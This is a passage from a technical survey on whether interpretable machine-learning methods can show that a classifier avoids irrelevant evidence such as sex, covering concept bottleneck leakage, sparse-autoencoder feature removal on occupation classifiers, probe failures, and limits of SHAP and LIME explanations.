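By 2025, Parisini and colleagues had identified several causes of leakage, including an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight on concept accuracy in training, and a final layer of the wrong form. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) went further in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, pointing out that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, the part of the model reserved for one concept could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

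### What bird models get from their concepts

The standard test for these models is a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how well the concepts alone identify the species. Using the annotators' yes-or-no answers for each photograph, their best classifier was correct 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models exceed 70% accuracy.

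They then compared three designs. A concept embedding model stores a list of numbers for each concept but shows users a single score. A third design, which they built for the comparison, must score each concept from one small patch of the photograph. For each design, they trained one simple classifier to identify the species from the displayed scores and another to do so from scores rounded to yes or no.

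| Design | Source of concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding | Each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Small patches | Each photograph | n/a | 25.2% | 21.8% |
| Standard | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Small patches | Species | n/a | 42.8% | 46.0% |

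With labels for each photograph, the embedding model's own accuracy was 15 points higher than its displayed scores could explain, so a user who read every score would still miss part of the basis for its decisions. The standard model's scores explained nearly all of its accuracy, but they carried far more about the species than the annotators' answers did. Rounding them removed only five points. (The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. Only one paid online worker annotated each photograph, and a network may see gradations that a yes or no leaves out.)

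The species labels make matters worse because most researchers give every photograph of a species the same 112 answers, taken from a majority vote, even if the bird's legs are out of sight. A network that recognises the species can therefore give every answer without using the wings. The species labels match the annotator's answers for the individual photograph only 82% of the time. The standard model matched the species labels about 95% of the time, which it could do only by inferring from other cues what is typical of the species.

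Saralajew and colleagues checked where the evidence came from by blurring the part of the bird that each concept names. The embedding model's scores fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The small-patch model responded more to blurring, but mostly to blurring of the head. When trained on species labels, its strongest evidence for a head concept was near the right spot 80% of the time, compared with 18% for body concepts. Heads are distinctive, so the model often used the head to score concepts for the body, wings and tail. Training on labels for each photograph narrowed the gap, to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

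Separately from leakage, a score for wing colour may be accurate and contain no extra information, yet be based on the wrong part of the picture. Similarly, a lender's employee might fill in "no missed payments" by looking at the applicant's address, and the final table would not reveal this.

### Retraining on shuffled concept labels

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a simple test for leakage:

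1. Give each training image the complete set of concept labels from another image, chosen at random. Leave the target labels alone.
2. Retrain the model with the same settings.
3. Measure how often it predicts the target correctly on new images.

The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the target, so a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, and any performance above chance is leakage.

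On a collection of everyday images in 100 classes, where chance is 1%, two designs with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%, and a design that models the concepts as correlated random quantities scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model scored 65.3%, about as well as with the right concept labels. This model takes its concepts from another network's ratings of how well a phrase fits an image, and its final layer reads those ratings as continuous numbers. Correcting concepts also suggested that the label-free model's concepts carry information beyond what their names describe. Setting 50 concepts to their proper values lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the same step raised a yes-or-no model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0%.

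A high score on the shuffled test is strong evidence against a design. A score at chance is weaker evidence in its favor, because the test is run on a retrained copy, not the model in use. The test also can't detect a wing concept that depends on the head, because shuffling breaks the connection between a bird's head and its wing label. The copy therefore doesn't learn the shortcut, but the original still has it.

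### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer, so that scores of 0.83 and 0.71 both become yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task. Models with continuous scores were still highly accurate, but models with yes-or-no concepts were only about 50% accurate, as they should be when the concepts don't help.

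Switching from continuous scores to yes-or-no concepts can reduce accuracy only slightly. In Park's comparison, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on images in ten classes, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on images in 100 classes.

Yes-or-no answers can still carry a lot of information in combination. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly splitting the space of possible digit images in two. The true yes-or-no values of 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and continuous scores for them reached 92%. An auditor could list all 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no concepts, but a hundred concepts allow too many combinations to list.

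A second remedy, from Almudévar and colleagues, adds a training penalty on the information that a concept's score contains about the image beyond the concept's true value, written I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ). For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls every unscaled score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the penalty reached zero, the score for bone spurs would reveal a patient's sex only as far as the true presence of spurs does. A network that makes mistakes will not reach zero, and the penalty lowers accuracy wherever the leaked information was helping.

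Other researchers model how concepts depend on one another. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so correcting one answer should change the estimate of the other. Park's version sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts and passes only yes-or-no answers to the final layer. Its accuracy was 72.4%, 71.5% and 40.0% on the three datasets, higher than with continuous scores in each case. This recovers accuracy without bringing back the leakage that the shuffled test detects, but the answer about the throat may now depend partly on the crown.

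Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the developer decide which concepts may affect which outcomes. In their clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "tops". A sparse final layer like this leaves fewer routes for leaked information, and they report that it can avoid leakage even with continuous scores. Sparsity alone doesn't ensure that the score for "tops" contains only information about whether the item is a top. When the concepts are too few to determine the class, the model needs a side channel, which carries information not covered by the named concepts straight to the final layer.

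### Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. An independently trained model with only 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds. A model with the same concepts and 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate.

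Such leakage is "benign", on this view, if each concept's representation divides into a part for the concept and a remainder R that meet two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that R keeps everything in the image X that helps to predict the label Y and that the concepts C leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

*Localisation* means that all of a concept's information about the label stays in that concept's own part, where a user can correct it. To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after someone has corrected every concept. With this penalty, the leaky bird model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species were the same as in the leak-free model, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points.

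Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied within months in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that correcting a concept can worsen a model's predictions by any amount, even if the model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as we like. In their experiments, the penalty reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm when users corrected only a few, as busy users would. Harm from these partial corrections fell substantially when they also penalised corrections that increase the error.

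The defence is reasonable for a developer who wants an accurate model with some useful named concepts, but it doesn't support a claim that decisions rest only on relevant evidence. One of the two bird models is 26 percentage points more accurate than the other, and that gain comes from information that none of the named concepts describes. The models' large weights are similar, but hundreds of small weights can still add up to a large effect.

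Sufficiency even conflicts with the claim. If a patient's sex is visible in an X-ray and improves the prediction in a way that nothing else in the image does, sufficiency requires the remainder to keep that information. "Benign" here means harmless to accuracy and to corrections, whether or not the decision-maker may use the information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about fairness and shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside on the grounds that they apply to neural networks in general.

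A developer who wants to make the claim would do better with a short list of yes-or-no concepts, trained independently of the label. Even then, a single yes-or-no answer can carry information about a patient's sex. To check for this, the developer would need to compare patients who share the same true answer for the concept. If a model finds bone spurs in 95% of the men who have them but only 80% of the women who have them, a wrong "no" is four times as likely for a woman with bone spurs as for a man with them, so the answer carries information about sex that the concept's name doesn't cover. The comparison requires each patient's sex and a trustworthy label for each concept. Concept labels are expensive because each added concept means annotating the whole dataset again. They are so scarce that 72 of the 123 papers Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed used the same photographs of birds.

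## Can sparse features inside a language model show what a classifier uses?

A developer of a concept bottleneck model has to choose and label the concepts before training. A sparse autoencoder instead finds recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity, and people name them afterwards. A developer could then read the names of the patterns that drive a classifier's decisions and switch off any that are unrelated to the task.

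### Guessing occupations from biographies

Researchers often test this idea on Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 online biographies of people from 28 occupations. The task is to infer a person's occupation from the rest of their biography, which could help recruiters whose candidates don't list their jobs in a standard format. Each biography has a gender label, based on whether it uses "she" or "he". A classifier can use gender as a shortcut because many of the occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

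Deleting pronouns from biographies doesn't remove the gender shortcut. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, removed names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained a model to tell women's biographies from men's. The model was right 68% of the time, even though they had weighted the data so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising occupations.

### Which words are relevant to an occupation?

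Some words that reveal gender are also good evidence of a person's job. "Computer" is slightly more typical of men's biographies, but few people would object if a classifier used it to recognise software engineers. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that a word is relevant to an occupation if it is significantly more common in the biographies of women in that occupation than in those of other women, and the same is true for men.

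Comparing people of the same sex excludes words that only reflect an occupation's sex ratio. Suppose "husband" appears often in nurses' biographies only because most nurses are women. Comparing nurses with everyone else would make the word look relevant, but it would fail the rule because it would be no more common in female nurses' biographies than in other women's. About 40% of words failed for each occupation. The rule is still statistical, so it would accept a word that happened to be more common in the biographies of nurses of both sexes for reasons unrelated to nursing.

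Cheng and colleagues also trained occupation classifiers, adjusted them for fairness in several standard ways, and tested what bias remained. Looking only at women, they measured whether the classifier in each occupation was more confident about those whose biographies read as more feminine. Then they checked whether this preference grew with the occupation's share of women. A score of 1 means that ranking occupations by this preference gives the same order as ranking them by their share of women, so the more male an occupation is, the more the classifier favours women whose biographies read like men's. A score of 0 means there is no such pattern.

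| How the classifier represents text | Adjustment | Typical gap between the sexes | Score, all words | Score, irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word counts | Adversarial training | 14 points | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Averaged word vectors | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Averaged word vectors | Adversarial training | 15 points | 0.55 | 0.13 |
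| BERT, a language model | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whose occupation the classifier correctly identifies. Setting a separate threshold for each sex removes this gap, but it can't change how the classifier ranks the women in an occupation, so the preference is as strong as before. Adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can infer gender from its predictions, weakened the preference but left large gaps.

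The last column measures femininity using only the words that failed the relevance rule. A clear pattern remained for the two simpler representations with separate thresholds, so relevant words can't fully explain the preference. The pattern disappeared for BERT.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor can read the words that a word-count classifier uses, but a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Individual numbers, called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning because most respond to many unrelated things.

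A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites this internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of numbers at one point in the model, the autoencoder gives

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each v is a feature, a fixed pattern across the list. Each f(x) is the strength of that feature in this piece of text, and most of these strengths are zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the error, the part that the sum does not reproduce. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret.

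Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders at many points in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as x has numbers. An average of 54 to 108 features were active at a time in the model's main pathway. The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in x.

### Removing the features that a person judges irrelevant

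Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier that was likely to rely on gender, because they had trained it, on top of Pythia-70M, only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. In this data, a rule that detects gender is right as often as a rule that detects occupation, so checking the classifier's answers against the labels could not show which rule it had learned.

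Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's predictions. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when the feature's strength is set to zero. A formula based on gradients estimates this for all features at once.
2. Have a person inspect each influential feature, by reading passages where it is most active and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
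3. Ablate the irrelevant features, which means switching them off.
4. If wanted, retrain the classifier's final layer on the original data with those features still off.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

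They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender when "professor" is read as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". With these equal groups, a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
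|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of male nurses and female professors. SHIFT corrected most of these errors without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. With retraining, it nearly matched the oracle.

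The human judgements were also useful. Ablating the features that people had picked worked at least as well as ablating the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers couldn't tell what almost any of them meant. Volunteers rated the most influential features in this classifier 81.5 out of 100 for how easy they were to interpret, compared with 36.0 for neurons. (The volunteers were machine-learning researchers, who may be better at this than most people.)

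### What a gender accuracy of 50% means

Half the people in the test set are women, so

gender accuracy = ½ + ½ × [P("nurse" | woman) − P("nurse" | man)].

A score of 50% therefore means the classifier predicts "nurse" equally often for women and men. This is statistical parity, which the split rule in the loan example satisfied even though it used sex directly. After SHIFT, the classifier predicted "nurse" 8 percentage points more often for women, down from 75 points.

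A classifier can also have a gender accuracy of 50% while treating the sexes very differently. Suppose it gets every man right and guesses at random for women. It predicts "nurse" for half of each sex, so its gender accuracy is 50%, but it is wrong about half the women. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this. The figures for SHIFT without retraining imply that the classifier correctly classified 76% of one of the two groups it had never seen, male nurses or female professors, and about 93% of the other.

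Even good results on all three measures wouldn't prove that the classifier ignores gender for each person, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. Changing only the gendered words in a biography would be a more direct test, much like the name-swap tests of hiring models (see "Can explanations and tests of an opaque model support the claim?").

The retrained classifier provides somewhat stronger evidence. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, so the classifier would have gained from any easily usable gender information. But its gender accuracy fell to 52.0%, which suggests that little of this information was left.

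All of this evidence concerns professors and nurses. A classifier that separates surgeons from psychologists would depend on other features, some of which may never have been active in the biographies the researchers studied. The test also measured only gender, so the 12 remaining features may carry information about race or age.

### What can remain after the edit

SHIFT keeps the autoencoder's error term, which has no label, so nobody can judge whether it is relevant to the task. Even a small share of the variance can contain a lot of information. Suppose x has a total variance of 100, and one direction in it is exactly +1 for women and −1 for men. If there are equal numbers of each, this direction accounts for 1% of the variance but identifies everyone's sex perfectly. If the autoencoder failed to reproduce it, the signal would remain after every ablation. Deleting the error isn't a practical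 solution, because removing the errors in the main pathway severely disrupted the model's performance on grammar tests when Marks and colleagues tried it.

People also never see the features that fall below the cut-off in the first step. A hundred features with small individual effects could together matter more than any one of the 67.

A single signal may also be spread over many features. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an automated version of SHIFT on four pairs of occupations. They ablated the 20 features most closely connected with gender, retrained the classifier, and calculated

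(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy).

By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment closed about 86% of the gap even without retraining. The best automated result closed 6.6% of it for professors and nurses, and between 1.3% and 4.5% for the other three pairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the automated version ablated fewer features, used autoencoders at only one layer and trained them on much less text. Still, the automated results show that switching off the features most strongly connected to gender can leave most of the gap.

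Gadgil and colleagues got their worst results when they pooled eight dictionaries that differed only in their random starting points. They suspect the pool contained more than 20 similar features for gender, so ablating 20 left others that still represented gender.

The dictionaries aren't very stable. Gadgil and colleagues retrained large autoencoders five times and compared each feature with its closest match in the other runs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was between 0.20 and 0.37, depending on the language model. Two developers studying the same classifier could therefore get quite different lists of features. Equally accurate points tables can also lead to different explanations of the same decision, but here even the classifier is the same.

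Finally, people may label a feature wrongly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether features were related to gender or to a profession, and compared its answers with their own on 60 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Even after they adjusted the model's instructions to improve the match, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model often missed connections that the researchers saw.

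This shows that the judgements aren't obvious, though it doesn't tell us how often the people in the SHIFT experiment were wrong. Marks and colleagues noticed that their volunteers often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar. Someone could easily label a feature "hospital work" without noticing that it is active mainly after the word "she". The label would then describe only part of the information the feature carries, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

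### Why a probe for gender can rely on occupation

Many developers use a probe instead of asking people to name features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept, such as gender, from a model's internal activity. Developers may treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of how much gender information that activity contains, or use the probe's weights to decide what to remove.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on the wrong information even when the right information is enough for perfect accuracy. A small example with two internal features, g for gender and p for occupation, shows why:

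| Person | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female professor | 3 | −1 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 |

The sign of g identifies everyone's gender, so a probe could classify everyone correctly without p. But common training methods tend towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The closest people are 1 unit from the boundary if the probe uses g alone, while all four are 1.41 units from it if the probe uses (g + p)/√2. The probe therefore gives occupation as much weight as gender, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

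If a developer now removes the direction that the probe found, the occupation feature changes from p to (p − g)/2. Its value becomes 0 for both the female nurse and the male professor, and 2 for the male nurse. A classifier that read only p was perfectly accurate and ignored gender, but after this attempt to remove gender, it depends on gender and can't tell a female nurse from a male professor.

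A probe can also fail to detect gender when a classifier uses it. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier that uses gender and always predicts occupation correctly, yet a probe applied to its final score predicts gender correctly only half the time. So a probe's accuracy, whether at 50% or above, doesn't prove whether a classifier uses gender.

The same problems appeared in experiments on four datasets. As the concept and the task became more closely correlated, a method that repeatedly removes whatever a probe finds destroyed more of the information needed for the task, and eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. When the original classifier didn't use the concept at all, the method made it either start using the concept or become less accurate.

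SHIFT is less prone to this problem because people look at what each feature responds to. Gadgil and colleagues used an automated version that picks features with a gender probe, so it could pick some that are about occupation instead.

### A cheaper method on larger models

Estimating the effect of every feature becomes expensive in large models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. For this task, they take the autoencoder features at a single layer and train a sparse linear classifier on them, minimising

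prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

The penalty pushes most weights towards zero. A person then examines the features with the largest weights and switches off those connected with gender. Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia-70M and on two larger Google models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The times don't include the work of examining the features.

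| Language model | Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst group | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 258 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% | 37 |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 356 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 47 |
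| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 477 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 908 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% | 107 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT, retrained | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% | 1,056 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso, retrained | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% | 125 |

(Yin and colleagues describe the gender column as how predictable gender is from the classifier's internal representation, which is a different quantity from the gender accuracy that Marks and colleagues reported. The SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M are the same in both papers, however.)

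CircuitLasso was about six to eight times as fast and roughly as accurate. The results for Gemma-2-2B also show that a gender figure near 50% can mean very little. After SHIFT without retraining, the figure was 51.6%, but the classifier was wrong about more than half of the people in its worst group. Perhaps the old final layer no longer suited the edited features and was biased towards one occupation for everyone. That would explain why retraining raised the worst-group accuracy to 92.4%.

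CircuitLasso also lets the developer claim that nothing in the error term can reach the final decision. Its classifier receives only the feature strengths, whereas SHIFT passes on the language model's edited activity with the error term included. In this respect, CircuitLasso's classifier is more like a points table. But it is a new classifier, so reading it doesn't explain the one the developer started with. As in other sparse models, the penalty may also keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. If a person then switches off the kept feature, retraining may give weight to another that nobody has examined.

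A much simpler approach did about as well on the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 hand-picked keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. Its occupation accuracy was 94.7%, its gender figure 50.0% and its worst-group accuracy 91.5%. For this task, at least, a developer could choose relevant concepts in advance and do without sparse autoencoders.

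### Removing gender from images

Some researchers question whether switching off features is the right way to remove a signal. A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights determine how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder weights are the patterns v that are summed to rebuild the activity. Switching off features, or ablation, removes their decoder patterns from that sum. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, instead combine the encoder weights of gender-related features into a single direction and remove that direction from the original activity.

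The test used representations of photographs of faces, not text. It measured how much the mix of men and women in photo search results differed from the mix in the whole collection, with 0 as the best score. The unedited model scored 0.114. A standard autoencoder method that switches features off raised the score to 0.260, though with a wide margin of error, and the encoder method lowered it to 0.079.

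A stronger version of the encoder method reduced gender information further, to 0.035, but it also lowered the AUC for classifying hair colour in the worst group from 0.75 to 0.63. Both versions find the gender direction by training a classifier to predict gender, so the warning about probes applies to them.

### Whether a complete list of features is likely

Bărbălau and colleagues describe a "recent wave of pessimism" about sparse autoencoders. In one evaluation they cite, the features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. In another, adding them to a practitioner's existing tools gave no consistent benefit. In a third, on making models forget particular topics, setting features to zero was ineffective, and changing many features at once had side effects at least as large as those of existing methods. None of these evaluations tested whether a classifier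 relies on irrelevant evidence, but they give a developer good reason to compare sparse features with simpler methods before trusting them.

Two leading research teams have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and fully understand how the parts interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

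An incomplete account is often enough for those purposes, and it can also refute a developer's claim. But to prove the claim, the developer would need a complete account, with nothing important left in the error term or below the cut-off. Researchers may get closer to one as work on the method continues. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, included early results on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

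## Can explanations and tests of an opaque model support the claim?

Without such an account, a developer has to defend an opaque model with either post hoc explanations or tests. A post hoc explanation is a description of the model's decision that a separate method produces after training. The two main kinds are attribution scores, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the opaque one. In a test, the developer changes something in the input, such as an applicant's name, and sees whether the decision changes.

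### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and working out the model's expected output after each. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in that expected output when we reveal the feature, taken over every possible order. With two features, the value of the first is

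φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)],

where v is the expected output given the features in brackets. In the version that Popoola and Sheppard describe, v is the model's average output among people who share those features with the applicant.

Suppose an opaque model approves everyone with no missed payments and ignores sex. Half the applicants are men, and 80% of men and 40% of women have clean records. To explain the approval of a man with a clean record, we need four numbers:

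| What we know about him | Expected approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 |
| Clean record | 1 |
| Man | 0.8 |
| Clean record and man | 1 |

His record gets ½(1 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.3, and his sex gets ½(0.8 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.1. These add up to 0.4, the amount by which his result exceeds the average. The model never uses sex, but sex still gets a quarter of the credit because men are more likely to have a clean record.

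Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values drawn at random from the whole population. Learning that the applicant is a man leaves the expected approval at 0.6, so sex gets 0 and his record gets 0.4. This version suits the no-forbidden-input claim better, but it assumes that the model's output is meaningful for combinations of features that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

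### When a score of zero is uninformative

The second version is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It is also *linear*, so in an additive model a feature's score depends only on that feature's graph and equals the graph's height at the applicant's value minus its average height.

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and the income graph's height there equals its population average. Her score for income is zero, whether the graph is flat at that point or so steep that an extra $1,000 would get her the loan. This is because the score measures the graph's height relative to that average, not its slope.

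Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in one feature of a person's data, and decides using only that feature's score. If the scoring method is complete and linear, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is calculated for the model on which the auditor does worst. Flipping a coin achieves 50% on both, which already reaches the limit. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near this person fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. This requires a flexible model, such as a neural network.

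The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores could still work for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. A score of zero for sex therefore isn't evidence that the model ignores it, though SHAP may still be useful for other questions, such as what sets an applicant apart from the average.

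A more reliable method is to change the feature many times and run the model each time. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change, because otherwise the model could respond only at values the auditor did not test.

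### Surrogates that fit some groups better than others

A developer trains a surrogate model to predict the opaque model's output rather than what people will do. A global surrogate, such as a short decision tree, imitates the opaque model for everyone, while a local surrogate imitates it for people similar to one individual. LIME, the best-known local method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the opaque model on them and fits a sparse linear model to the results.

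Drawing conclusions about the opaque model from a surrogate requires assuming that the two make the same predictions for the same reasons. Rudin objected to ProPublica's formula for COMPAS because the reasons may differ. Fidelity measures only agreement, usually as the share of people for whom both models make the same prediction.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately for different groups. These are their results for surrogates of neural networks, in percentage points:

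| Prediction and groups | Surrogate | Worst group, below average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | LIME | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Additive model | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Decision tree | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| High income (Adult), by sex | LIME | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| High income (Adult), by sex | Additive model | 0.8 | 2.4 |
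| High income (Adult), by sex | Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | LIME | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Additive model | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Decision tree | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | LIME | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | Additive model | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reoffending, by race | Decision tree | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and for LIME on the Adult data, and small elsewhere. The worst-served group can be the majority. For LIME on the Adult data, men fare worse than women by 20.6 points but are only 6.9 points below the average, so they must make up about two thirds of the people.

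SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output. This is consistent with the theorem above, since a correct total doesn't make the individual scores informative. The gaps grew when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP and LIME to fewer features, which makes explanations easier to read. Training the surrogates to do better on the cases they got wrong, or training them on equal numbers from each group, reduced some gaps but not others.

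A surrogate can be equally faithful to an opaque model for two groups and still hide a difference in how the model treats them. Suppose the model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the surrogate agrees with it on 90 people in each group. If the surrogate wrongly refuses ten men and wrongly approves ten women, it approves 50 of each, so the explanation doesn't show the model's 20-point gap in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in the approval gap from model to surrogate always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative.

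An auditor who has the opaque model's decisions can compare approval rates directly. Someone who sees only the surrogate is more likely to be misled. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods cannot certify fair reasoning, and they also warn that an explanation from an interested party can misrepresent the model.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Explanations have helped researchers find shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. For example, LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But a person looking at the picture could easily have thought of snow as a possible shortcut.

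Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images in one class. When they added the shortcut to other images, the models moved more than 85% of them into that class, which confirmed that the models relied on it.

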